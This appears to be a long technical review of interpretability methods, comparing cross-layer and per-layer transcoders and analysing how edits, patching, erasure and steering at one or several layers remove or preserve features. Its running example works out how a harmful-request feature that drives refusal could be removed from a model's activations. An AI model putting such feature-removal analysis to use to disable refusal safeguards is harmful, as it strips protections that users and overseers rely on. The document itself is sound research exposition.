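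One might hope to catch such a circuit by testing it on inputs it never trained on. Georg Lange, who trained the CLTs for this study, agrees that a faithful circuit should hold up there too. But he thinks that faithfulness requires more, since two networks could multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different procedures. The XOR network bears him out. The four functions above, added together, give exactly the network's value of $i$ for all inputs between $-1$ and $1$, including the fractions in between. They differ only outside that range. For $a = 0.25$, $b = -0.25$, $c = 1.5$ and $d = -1.5$, the network gives 1 and the four functions give 0.5. (The trained CLT's weights need not have been exactly these.)

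A more serious doubt is whether the example carries over to larger problems. With only 16 inputs, a lookup table can be small. For a network with $n$ pairs, the two-step method needs $2n + 1$ neurons, while a table with a latent for each true combination needs $2^n$ latents. For two pairs, that is five neurons against four latents, so the table is smaller. For twenty pairs, it is 41 neurons against more than a million latents. According to the study, such shortcuts may be infeasible in higher dimensions. However, a CLT trained on text has to reproduce only the combinations that come up often, and a dictionary with millions of latents has room for many of those.

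### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

Nobody knows the true circuits of a trained language model, so the researchers looked for indirect signs of the same shortcut. If first-layer latents take over the work of later ones, a CLT should have many active latents in early layers and few in late ones. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer and about 12 to 15 active per layer on average. The CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while the PLTs, trained with the same procedure, had roughly equal numbers across layers. This rules out the explanation that early activations simply need more latents.

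But a CLT should also produce this imbalance when it works as intended. If a feature appears at layer 0 and later layers only strengthen it, a faithful CLT will have one early latent for it, and the PLTs will have one at each layer. The counts therefore can't show whether the CLT correctly merged repeated features or skipped a step in the model's computation. The researchers make the same point about persistent features and shortcuts in general.

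Their second comparison used attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. On 60 prompts (memorised text, sentences written for the purpose and passages from the internet), they added up the positive edges in each graph and computed what share came from latents in the first $n$ layers. With PLTs, the share grew about evenly with depth, whereas with the CLT nearly all of the total came from layers 0 and 1. This result is more extreme than the counts for GPT-2 and harder to explain by amplification alone, since that explanation would mean a 26-layer model computes almost nothing new after its second layer. However, the *circuit-tracer* developers trained the CLT, while the PLTs came from Google DeepMind's earlier Gemma Scope release, so differences in size or training may account for part of the gap.

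### Two circuits for one licence

The study spends the most time on a sentence from the MIT licence, a widely used software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with almost complete certainty. Circuits drawn with PLTs and CLTs differ in how they explain this prediction.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late latents combine at the word "or". One promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "sale". The other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs in the present tense. Both get input from latents for general patterns, such as the "and/or" construction and the context of software licensing, and have a few direct connections from the licence's own words. This suggests that the model uses its ordinary grammar and that memorisation only adds a correction. The CLT graph also has "sell" latents, but they connect mostly to latents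 in layers 0 and 1 that encode single words or are active nearly all the time. It has no counterpart to the present-tense latents. On its own, the CLT graph suggests that the model just looks up a memorised sentence.

The researchers checked whether the present-tense latents were just an artefact of this sentence. They generated 20 prompts that contain lists of present-tense verbs and 20 that don't. The latents were active at the expected place in 11 of the first 20 and in none of the others. Setting them to a moderately negative value changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". In an invented licence, the same edit shifted the model's predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing".

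These results show that a general present-tense feature probably exists in Gemma 2 and that the CLT missed it. They are weaker evidence about how the model arrives at "sell", because the researchers steered latents in layers 22 and 25, and 25 is the last layer. That close to the output, almost any direction that favours one verb form over another would change the word's ending, whether or not the model normally uses it to complete the licence. The researchers acknowledge that Gemma 2 may use a shallow lookup here, in which case the CLT is right and the PLTs have added structure that the model doesn't use. Alternatively, this CLT may lack a latent that a larger one would have learned. Lange replies that the loss favours such omissions in general, but that more case studies are needed to show this.

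Lange reports that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences and that the group had no explanation for this. The result also points against the lookup account. If the model completed these sequences by mapping early words directly to the output, they should be the easiest case for CLTs, which are good at representing such mappings.

### Per-layer transcoders can be wrong too

The study judges CLTs partly by comparison with PLTs, so it matters how far PLTs can be trusted. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example of a single-layer transcoder failing. The model to be explained computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. A transcoder trained on random lists recovers these neurons. Olah then made about 5% of the training data a single repeated list, with 1 in the first three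 places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned a special latent for that list, though the model treats it like any other, because this one latent could replace the three that would otherwise be active. This happened only when the data contained repetition and the transcoder was under pressure to be sparse.

The MIT licence appears in thousands of files, so it is a repeated data point, and Olah's result suggests that a sparse dictionary may memorise it even if the model doesn't. The CLT could do this, and memorisation could equally have produced the licence-specific connections in the PLT graph.

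Olah also argues that a per-layer transcoder (PLT) can differ only so much from the model's computation, because it has to predict the true residual stream after each nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs that agree on the contents of memory after every operation are probably the same program. A CLT must also reproduce every layer's output, but its layer-1 latents can help reproduce layer 7's output without passing through layers 2 to 6. Both can therefore misdescribe what happens within a step, but a CLT can also get the number of steps wrong.

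As a possible remedy, Olah compared the Jacobians of the original model and the transcoder. A layer's Jacobian is the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, so it shows which inputs affect each output. In the absolute-value model, each output responds only to its own input, but the special latent makes each of the first three outputs respond to all of the first three inputs. When Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians, the special latent disappeared. The same check would in principle detect the CLT's mismatch with the XOR network. When the answer is true, the second layer's output rises one for one with $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, but the CLT has no active latent at that layer, so its derivatives there are zero. Olah presents this work as preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match in real models, where superposition blurs the Jacobian.

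*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* applies a Jacobian test to PLTs for real models, with mixed results. In 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, some latents are copies of single MLP neurons, with encoder and decoder vectors that point in nearly the same directions as the neuron's. The neuron is usually active when its copy is, but the copy is active only about a third as often. Copies are rare in early layers but account for about half of all latent activity in late ones. They match the MLP's Jacobian well, while the other latents match it poorly. Copies also recur when training starts from a different random state. Of the 32,000 latents in a dictionary trained on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, about 9,800 had a close match in a second dictionary of the same size, and 7,600 of those were neuron copies.

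So the late part of a PLT circuit often corresponds to something in the network, while many of the remaining latents may be due more to the training run. The same test could be run on the present-tense latents, which are in late layers, where neuron copies are common. If they matched neurons, it would be hard to argue that they were artifacts of the PLTs.

The comparison also undermines reconstruction error as a measure of success. The researchers kept only the most active neurons at each layer and fitted a linear map to their combined output. This method had much higher reconstruction error than the transcoders, but its predictions were closer to the original model's. Some of what transcoders learn must therefore help rebuild the activations without affecting what the model does.

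### The greater-than mechanism in GPT-2

Researchers can also test CLTs on a mechanism already worked out by other means. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small predicts a number greater than 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that particular MLP neurons produce this behaviour by suppressing years before the starting year and promoting later ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a CLT with 589,824 latents on GPT-2 small and applied it to this task. The replacement model's predictions matched GPT-2's on 59% of tokens.

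Goodfire drew the graph for the 1711 prompt and collected the most influential latents. To find what each latent does, they multiplied its activation by the sum of its decoder vectors and measured how much the result promotes each possible year. They repeated this for about a hundred starting years.

The CLT found relevant latents without any task-specific experiments. The one with the strongest effect on the answer "18" is in layer 8, and on ordinary text it is active just before later years in passages full of dates, including one in Roman numerals. But it promotes numbers above 60 more or less regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 1790. Other latents are extremely narrow. One contributes only when the starting year is between 6 and 14, and another only when it is 11. Another latent promotes small numbers, which is wrong for the task, and another promotes even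 numbers after odd ones. On ordinary text, this last latent is active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

The neurons that Hanna and colleagues found respond to the starting year in a more orderly way. The CLT's version looks more like a collection of special cases, as one would expect from the XOR network. But Goodfire chose latents from a single prompt, so it was bound to find some specific to 11, and the researchers think combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. They add that their measure treats each latent in isolation and may not suit latents that write to many layers.

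Goodfire's results are some evidence that CLTs don't always push everything into the first layers. Judging by their index numbers, all nine latents that Goodfire describes in detail lie in layers 7 to 9 of the twelve (counting from 0). Goodfire picked them by hand and looked only at the last token, so they aren't a representative sample. But at that token the CLT evidently kept a good deal of late computation, even though it was trained on the same model in which the other study found activity heavily concentrated in the first layer.

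Narrow latents are a problem for sparse dictionaries generally. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all of them. The latents also grew more specific as the CLT grew larger. For addition, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues contrast the latents in attribution graphs, which work like entries in a lookup table, with other research that found numbers arranged in a helix and added by trigonometry. They conclude that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into separate pieces. A graph may therefore describe a single prompt correctly but give little idea of the general method.

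### Training CLTs differently

The unfaithful-circuits study proposes several changes to how CLTs are trained but tests none of them. The researchers expect the most from a penalty that adds up decoder norms layer by layer. Hansen tried this informally on the Qwen 3 models, and it changed little. He looked only at how active latents were spread over the layers, which is an indirect sign of skipped steps, so it remains unclear whether the penalty works. He suggests that a separate term to penalise decoder norms directly might help.

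Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, for example five. In an 80-layer model this would also remove most of the decoder weights. It would stop a latent at layer 1 from accounting for the output of layer 20, but it wouldn't prevent shorter jumps. The XOR network has two layers, so even a window of two would leave its shortcut in place.

Whatever the penalty, the two explanations of a long span make different, testable predictions about the network. Hiding the earlier layers' contribution from the later ones should leave the later outputs unchanged if the layers compute the feature in parallel, but should make those outputs collapse if the later layers depend on the earlier result, as they do in the XOR network. The study recommends this test over removing single neurons, which would damage the output in both cases. Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs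 by editing groups of latents, and the predictions are more accurate a few layers after the edit than further on. These edits confirm that the latents matter for the output, but they don't isolate the link between two layers, which is where amplification and joint construction differ.

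## When an edit at one layer removes the whole feature

Attribution graphs don't show whether several layers build a feature in parallel or pass it along a chain. In a chain, an edit at one early layer can remove the whole feature, but if the layers build it in parallel, the same edit removes only the part that earlier layers have already written.

### What later layers can read

In a standard transformer, a layer gets its input only from the residual stream, which its attention heads also read at earlier token positions. Let $H_l$ be the stream vectors at all token positions after layer $l$. Everything the model computes from then on is a function of $H_l$:

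$\mathrm{output} = G_l(H_l)$

Here $G_l$ stands for all the layers after $l$. If two runs have the same $H_l$, every later activation is the same too, however many layers helped to produce $H_l$.

Some edits at one layer remove a feature entirely. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "How do I steal a car?" and, after layer 10, replaces the residual stream at every position with the one from "How do I wash a car?". From layer 11 on, the model runs exactly as it would on the harmless question, so none of the harmful-request feature remains, even if it normally spans layers 10 to 25. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this technique of overwriting activations with those from another prompt.

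Replacing the whole state has little practical use because the model then answers a different question. A useful edit changes much less, often a single direction, and the feature may survive in whatever the edit leaves unchanged.

The argument also requires that later layers have no other source of input, and some recent models give them one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replace the plain sum of layer outputs with a weighted average. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula for the input to layer $l$:

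$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i$

Here $v_0$ is the token's embedding, $v_i$ is the stored output of layer $i$, and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ sum to 1. If a researcher removes a direction $d$ from the input to layer 11, the stored output of layer 10 still contains it, and layer 12 can read it there. A complete edit has to remove $d$ from every stored output. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses this design (Kimi, 2026).

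*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a second exception, cross-layer attention. An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from the tokens it can attend to, which determines how much information it copies from each token's values. In cross-layer attention, only some layers compute keys and values, and later layers reuse them. If layer 11 reuses keys and values from layer 10, an edit between the two layers doesn't change them, so layer 11 can still copy a feature that was in the stream before layer 10.

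### How a feature can survive an edit

Later layers may rebuild the feature from information that the edit left in place. In the car-theft example, removing $d$ after layer 10 leaves the words "steal" and "car" in the stream, and a later MLP that responds to those words can write the feature again. For this reason, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removes a direction at all 80 layers of a language model.

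Experiments on BERT, an older language model, show that later layers rebuild an erased feature in some settings but not in others. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) linearly erased each word's part of speech at one layer and then trained probes at later layers. When BERT could see the words themselves, erasure at any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of later probes by only about 6 to 13 percentage points. In another setting, later probes reached only 33 to 42% accuracy after erasure at the second layer.

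Rebuilding also complicates comparisons between layers. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a more precise method of linear erasure and used it to erase part of speech from BERT at one layer at a time. Erasing it at layers up to 8 only mildly affected BERT's predictions of missing words, and erasing it at layer 11 hurt them most. The paper suggests that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11, although probes detect it best at earlier layers. Alternatively, early erasures may have done less damage because BERT had more layers left in which to rebuild the information.

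The edited direction may also be only part of how the network represents the feature at that layer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing one direction therefore doesn't test whether a model needs a property. A researcher can fit a new probe to the edited activations to see whether the property is still readable. Researchers often rescale each dimension of the activations before fitting a probe. The paper also warns that unless they convert the probe's direction back to the original scale, the edit removes a different direction from the one they tested.

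An MLP is nonlinear, so it may still be able to read the property when no linear probe can any more. Suppose harmful requests have readings of (1, 1) or (−1, −1) along two directions, and harmless ones have (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No linear probe can separate the two groups, but an MLP can do it with two neurons, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-y)$ is 2 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one.

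Erasing more dimensions makes this less likely but also removes other information. *Amnesic Probing* uses INLP, which repeatedly fits a probe and removes its directions, and can remove hundreds of dimensions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP with two newer methods. In two of three cases, removing random dimensions hurt the model's main task more than INLP did, so the damage from INLP did not show that the model needed the erased property. The newer methods passed this comparison with random removal.

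Finally, the edit may come too late or miss some token positions. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) notes that attention heads can recover information many layers after the model wrote it at another position. For example, a head at layer 11 might copy the harmful-request feature from the word "steal" to the end of the prompt. Removing the feature at layer 14 only at the position of "steal" leaves the copy intact. Removing it at every position would still leave a refusal feature that layer 13 had already computed from it. The edit also has to stay on while the model writes its reply, because each new token passes through the early layers, which may write the feature again.

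### Two networks with the same activations

The effect of an edit at one layer depends on what the later layers read. In two invented networks, layers 10, 11 and 12 add 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 along the harmful-request direction $d$. Nothing else writes along $d$, so the reading rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 1 across these layers.

In the parallel network, all three layers read a signal of strength $s = 1$ that an earlier layer wrote along a direction perpendicular to $d$. They add $0.5s$, $0.3s$ and $0.2s$.

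In the chain network, only layer 10 reads that signal. Layer 11 adds 0.6 times what it reads along $d$, which is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. Layer 12 adds 0.25 times what it reads, which is $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$.

All the readings scale in proportion to $s$ and are the same in both networks, so a dictionary trained on either network gets the same data and gives the feature the same span.

The table gives the reading along $d$ after layer 12 for different edits. Silencing a layer means setting its MLP's output to zero.

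| Edit | Parallel network | Chain network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove $d$ from the stream after layer 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Remove $d$ from the stream after layer 11 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Remove $d$ from the stream after layer 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Silence layer 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Silence layer 11 | 0.7 | 0.625 |
| Silence layer 12 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When a researcher removes $d$ after layer 10, the signal $s$ is still in the stream. In the parallel network, layers 11 and 12 read it and add their usual 0.3 and 0.2. In the chain network, layers 11 and 12 have no input along $d$, so they add nothing. Removing $d$ after layer 12 clears the feature from the stream in both networks because no later layer writes along $d$, but it can't undo anything that layers 11 and 12 have already computed from the feature.

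Silencing layer 11 removes its 0.3 but leaves the 0.5 from layer 10 in the stream. In the parallel network, layer 12 still adds 0.2. In the chain network, layer 12 reads 0.5 instead of 0.8 and adds only 0.125. The chain network loses 0.375 in total, 0.3 from layer 11's own contribution and 0.075 through layer 12. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) calls these the direct and indirect effects of a component, which together make up its total effect. Changing layer 11's output weights so that it can't write along $d$ gives the same results.

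Editing one MLP's output can still remove the whole feature. In the chain network, silencing layer 10 does this because the other two contributions depend on it.

The two networks also respond differently to steering. Adding 0.5 along $d$ after layer 10 raises the final reading in the parallel network from 1 to 1.5. In the chain network, it raises the reading to 2, because layers 11 and 12 amplify the addition along with the original feature.

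Silencing layers one at a time can hide what each layer contributes in the parallel network. Suppose a model refuses whenever the final reading is above 0.4. In the parallel network, silencing any one layer leaves a reading of at least 0.5, so the model still refuses and no layer seems to matter. Heimersheim and Nanda compare parallel components to an OR gate, where either input is enough, and recommend the reverse experiment for such cases. The experimenter runs the model on a harmless prompt but replaces one component's output with its output from the harmful prompt. Replacing only layer 10's output gives a reading of 0.5, so the model refuses.

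Real layers may combine the two designs. If layers 11 and 12 each took half of their contribution from $s$ and half from $d$, removing $d$ after layer 10 would leave about 0.27. A layer might also write more of the feature when its input contains less of it than usual, and researchers have measured this kind of compensation in language models.

### When the direction changes with depth

Both networks keep the feature along the same direction, but Lindsey and colleagues found that most crosscoder latents change direction between layers. Suppose that layer 10 writes 1 unit along $d$, and that layer 12 reads it, cancels it and writes 1 unit along a perpendicular direction $e$. Removing $d$ after layer 10 leaves layer 12 with nothing to convert, so the feature never appears along $e$. After layer 12, removing $d$ has no effect because the feature is already along $e$.

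The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. A researcher might find $e$ with a probe at layer 12 and remove it after layer 10, where the stream has nothing along $e$ yet. Layer 12 then writes the feature as usual. The researcher might conclude that no edit at layer 10 can remove the feature, although the same edit with $d$ would have removed all of it.

If a feature's direction turns partway from the edited direction, the edit removes only part of the feature. When the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.7, the edit leaves a vector $\sqrt{1 - 0.7^2} \approx 0.71$ times as long as the original.

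Removing a direction at every layer keeps later layers from rebuilding it, but can miss a feature whose direction changes between layers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* removed a direction found at layer 40 from all 80 layers. Responses with a pattern the paper calls derailing fell from 21 to 9 of 50 in one half of the experiment, and from 23 to 5 of 50 in the other. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. The paper concludes that the direction accounts for most of the behaviour but not all of it. The rest might depend on the same feature along another direction at other layers, or on something unrelated.

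Layers can use the same part of the residual stream and still represent a feature along different directions. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measured the subspace that transformer layers use. Layers 8 to 11 together used 183 dimensions, only slightly more than the roughly 175 used by the layer with the largest subspace. Four subspaces that didn't overlap would have needed about 600. A feature's direction could therefore change a lot between layers while staying within those 183 dimensions.

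The same researchers also built a small circuit inside trained models. They installed an attention head that writes to an otherwise unused direction whenever a chosen token occurs, and a later MLP unit that reads this direction and promotes a chosen output token. Because they chose the direction, they didn't have to estimate it, a step they found limits the accuracy of their edits. Removing the direction anywhere between the two components should disable the circuit, because the unit has nothing else to read. In a circuit the model learned by itself, researchers would first have to find the direction.

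### Breaking the hand-off between layers

Predicting what will remain of a feature after an edit at one layer requires knowing which directions carry the feature at that layer, which inputs the later layers use to compute their part of it, and what the model has already done with it, such as copying it to other token positions. A crosscoder can suggest the directions, and probes can find the copies. Identifying the inputs that later layers use requires an intervention.

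*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that, in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, skipping a single layer in the second half had a much smaller effect on later computations than skipping one in the first half. *The Hydra Effect* reports that removing one layer usually affects only a few later ones. Both results suggest that many layers work more like the parallel network than like the chain. But layers in the second half also contribute less to the stream, so skipping one removes less, and an average over everything a layer writes is weak evidence about a particular feature.

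Path patching tests a particular connection by changing what one component receives from another while the rest of the network runs normally. For the invented networks, a researcher would record layer 10's output on a matched harmless prompt, then run the harmful prompt with the recorded output replacing layer 10's real output in the input to layers 11 and 12. Everything after layer 12 would still receive the real output.

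In the parallel network, layers 11 and 12 don't depend on layer 10's output, so the final reading is still 1. In the chain network, those two layers add nothing, so only layer 10's own 0.5 is left.

The researcher has to block layer 10's connection to layer 12 as well as its connection to layer 11. If only layer 11 is blocked from reading layer 10's output, layer 12 still reads 0.5 and adds 0.125, for a total of 0.625. Measuring the direct connection from layer 10 to layer 12 requires holding layer 11's output fixed, as *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) did with other attention heads in its path patching experiments. In the chain network, that connection contributes 0.125.

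The result also depends on how much of layer 10's output the researcher hides. If layers 11 and 12 stop writing the feature when only the part along $d$ is hidden, they are amplifying it. If they stop only when the whole output is hidden, they depend on something else from layer 10, like the intermediate values in the XOR network. Removing $d$ after layer 10 would then be only a partial edit, even though the layers form a chain.

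Heimersheim and Nanda similarly distinguish amplification from mediation, in which a component's whole effect passes through a later one. Ordinary patching gives the same result for both, but path patching separates them.

A later attention head can use the earlier component's output in two ways. The head may copy the feature, or the feature may determine which tokens the head attends to. A test that holds attention patterns fixed, as attribution graphs do, misses the second. Before any test, comparing the weights can show whether the directions that the earlier component writes line up with those that the later one reads. A strong match shows that the connection exists, but not that the model uses it on a given prompt.

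*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) describes a real case similar to the parallel network. The language model it studies often relies on a name in the prompt, even after the researchers swap the names. They blocked the attention links from a marker token to the name, one layer at a time. Blocking them at layer 16 lowered the rate of this shortcut by 41.2 percentage points, and blocking them at layer 13, 17 or 20 lowered it by at least 5 points. Blocking four neighbouring layers together had a larger effect than blocking any single layer. The researchers conclude that several layers read the name redundantly, so after an edit at one of them, the others can still read it.

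Replacing the outputs of all the attention heads in one layer with their averages lowered the shortcut rate by at most about 12 points, with the largest drop at layer 12. Layer 16 contains heads that favour the name and heads that work against it, so the effects of replacing all their outputs together probably mostly cancel out.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results, including those from path patching, apply only to the kinds of prompts in the experiment. A layer might amplify the harmful-request feature in plain questions about car theft but detect it independently when the request is part of a story. An edit at layer 10 would then remove the feature from the plain questions but leave part of it in the story.

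## Experiments that edit a feature at one layer or several

The closest tests of the claim about single-layer edits change more at once than path patching does. Researchers have changed a CLT latent's output over a range of layers, steered matched SAE latents at many layers, and deleted whole layers. How much of a feature or behaviour remains depends on how later layers respond to the edit.

### Editing a latent that writes to many layers

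Ameisen and colleagues check their attribution graphs by editing the original model. They change a latent's activation and replace its usual contribution to the MLP outputs with the altered one. An edge in the graph sums the effects of what a CLT latent writes at several layers, so changing the latent's decoding at a single layer affects only part of the edge. In the earlier example, editing the harmful-request latent's decoding at layer 10 changes 2 of the 6 units that reach the refusal latent.

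In the network itself, the same edit might remove all 6 units, if layers 11 and 12 only amplify what layer 10 wrote.

Ameisen and colleagues warn that subtracting the latent's contribution at every layer during a forward pass may double count its effect, because subtracting it at one layer may already weaken what the next layer writes.

Constrained patching records the MLP outputs from an unedited run, alters them over a chosen range of layers, and holds them at the altered values during a new run. MLPs inside the range can't react to the edit, so no contribution is counted twice. After the last layer in the range, the model runs normally.

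In both invented networks, layers 10, 11 and 12 add 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 along the harmful-request direction $d$, so a CLT could learn the same layer-10 latent for both, with those three amounts as its contributions. The table gives the reading along $d$ after layer 12 when a researcher tries to remove the latent.

| Edit | Parallel network | Chain network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Constrained patching, layer 10 only | 0.5 | 0 |
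| Constrained patching, layers 10 and 11 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Constrained patching, layers 10 to 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtracting each contribution as the model runs | 0 | −0.575 |

The last row shows the double counting. In the chain network, layer 11 has nothing to read after the edit at layer 10, so it adds nothing, and subtracting 0.3 takes the reading to −0.3. Layer 12 then adds 0.25 times that, or −0.075, and subtracting another 0.2 gives −0.575.

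Constrained patching over all three layers removes the feature from both networks, but the result doesn't distinguish the networks because the patching stops layers 11 and 12 from reacting. Patching over a shorter range of layers does distinguish them.

Constrained patching also leaves out effects inside the range. Suppose a refusal latent at layer 11 reads the harmful-request feature and the range covers layers 10 to 12. The edit reduces the refusal latent's input, but the MLP outputs at layers 11 and 12 still contain its full contribution, because the researchers fixed them in advance. Ameisen and colleagues describe an alternative, iterative patching, which recomputes every latent that reads from a layer within the range. The refusal latent then weakens, and so does its output. At the end of the range, they put the resulting residual stream back into the model.

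Iterative patching covers more of the edit's effects, but only as the CLT represents them. It also encodes and decodes the activations repeatedly, so errors can build up. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing individual edges because it changes less.

### Choosing the layers

Their main example is an acronym. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". In the graph, latents for each word activate latents that promote its initial, and these activate groups that the researchers label "say DA_" and "say DAG". To test this, they set the latents for a word to the negative of their normal activations and kept attention patterns fixed. Suppressing each word weakened the latents for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_".

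In the graph, the "Analytics" latents affect the answer mostly through groups at layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 as they extended the range, then shrink towards the final layer. For example, a range that ends at layer 15 fixes the MLP outputs at layers 13 to 15, including most of what "say DA_" normally writes there, so the later latents can't pass on the loss of "Analytics" through those outputs. The researchers tested this with a large steering factor, starting every range at layer 1 and varying the last layer.

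The shrinking at late layers is thus a product of the method and isn't evidence of where the feature is present. The layers before the plateau are more informative. If editing each additional layer increases the effect, the layers probably contribute separately, as in the parallel network. If editing a range of one or two layers already produces the full effect, either the later layers depend on the earlier ones or the latent writes little after that range.

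For each group in the acronym experiment, the researchers used the range of layers that suppressed the answer most. They acknowledge that they typically choose the layer with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to check whether a group of latents matters at all, but the largest of many measurements tends to overstate the typical effect. A result for the best range also doesn't show whether a single layer would have been enough.

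### How well the graphs predict an edit

To measure accuracy more systematically, Ameisen and colleagues removed each latent in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded the relative change in the activations of later latents. The constrained range ran from the latent's own layer to two layers later, a choice they call arbitrary. The Spearman correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both rank the pairs of latents in the same order. Because the influence score has no sign, they compared it with the absolute size of each effect, so the correlation doesn't test whether the graph correctly predicts the direction of a change.

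The method also guarantees some agreement between predicted and measured effects. With attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one latent on another follows from fixed weights, so an experiment has to confirm it when the edited range of layers ends at the target's layer. If latent A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A is nearly certain to weaken B, so Ameisen and colleagues say the real test is whether C weakens too.

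In a second test, the researchers disturbed the whole local replacement model and the original model in the same way, then compared the resulting changes at each later layer. One layer after the disturbance, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent with the replacement model getting the size of the change right and its direction partly wrong, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. An appendix gives a range of 60 to 80% for the similarity with the largest dictionary.

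The errors compound over further layers. The direction of the change becomes gradually less accurate, while its size can become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect this happens because the local replacement model fixes the normalisation denominators, which change with the residual stream in the original model. PLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities. Their squared error was lower one layer after the edit but grew slightly faster over several layers with the largest dictionaries.

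A graph therefore predicts an edit's effects fairly well over the next few layers but poorly many layers later. This limits what CLTs can show about edits to features that span much of a model.

The strength of the edits matters too. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set latents to negative multiples of their normal activations, because setting them to zero didn't change the answer enough. In the acronym example, multiplying the "say _A" group, which has only one latent, by −1 hardly affected the answer, but multiplying it by −5 did. They suspect that their edits capture only part of the mechanism, even when the latents play the expected role. For example, if a feature has a value of 1 and a latent accounts for half of it, setting the latent to zero leaves 0.5, while reversing its sign leaves 0. So even an edit over the best range of layers can miss part of a feature, and the cause may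 be the dictionary rather than the number of layers edited.

The researchers who built the XOR network had hoped that CLTs would make steering easier, because a CLT represents a feature once instead of again at every layer. They often found that CLTs made it harder. They give no measurements, and they don't consider this proof that CLTs misdescribe the model. Still, the result is consistent with the need for negative factors, and it means that a single latent spanning many layers isn't necessarily a convenient way to steer the feature.

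### Steering matched SAE latents

A researcher can also edit a feature at several layers with ordinary SAEs, after finding the latents that represent it at each layer. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues did this for Gemma 2 2B in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025). They took a latent in the residual stream after some layer and looked for the most similar decoder direction in the stream before that layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output. Repeating this from layer to layer gives a graph of a feature's possible predecessors. The method lets several latents share a predecessor, unlike the one-to-one matching of Balagansky and colleagues.

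They first tested whether removing a predecessor switches off the later latent. If a latent has activation $a$ and decoder vector $v$, they changed the activations at that point to

$h + (r - 1)\,a\,v$

where $r = 0$ removes the latent's contribution and $r = 1$ leaves it unchanged. They applied this to about 13,000 latents at layers 6, 12 and 18, one token at a time. Removing one predecessor had less effect when the latent had others that were also active. In most cases, the researchers had to remove all the active predecessors to switch the latent off.

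In the mixed cases, which resemble the two invented networks, a latent has one predecessor in the incoming stream and another in the MLP output. Removing the one in the stream often switched off the one in the MLP output too, which suggests that the MLP was reading the feature from the stream, as in a chain. But the target latent stayed active with no matched predecessor left about as often as it switched off. Laptev and colleagues conclude that their method misses some of the causes.

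Next, Laptev and colleagues tried to keep the model off a topic. They had it continue "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is" while suppressing latents for scientific concepts. GPT-4o-mini scored the text for coherence and for how strongly it was about the topic. Suppressing the matched latents at one layer worked to some extent, and stronger edits worked better but had to be made at earlier layers. Suppressing them at every layer from 0 up to a chosen layer worked better than editing one layer and depended less on the exact strength. The researchers think that several small changes distort the activations less than one large change.

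This is the most direct evidence here that editing several layers helps, but the cumulative edit also changes more latents than the single-layer edit, so its advantage may come partly from covering more of the topic at each layer. The baseline wasn't a single-layer edit either, since the ten starting latents came from seven different layers. The test also used only one prompt.

Adding a topic gave a more mixed result. The researchers started from layer-12 latents for anger, mental health, weddings and religion, and asked the model to continue "I think". Steering at one layer was enough to introduce a topic. Steering at several layers usually strengthened it but could make the text less coherent. The best single layer wasn't always layer 12. In a small additional test with research methods as the topic, it was layer 5, which had none of the starting latents, although the researchers hadn't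 tuned the settings properly.

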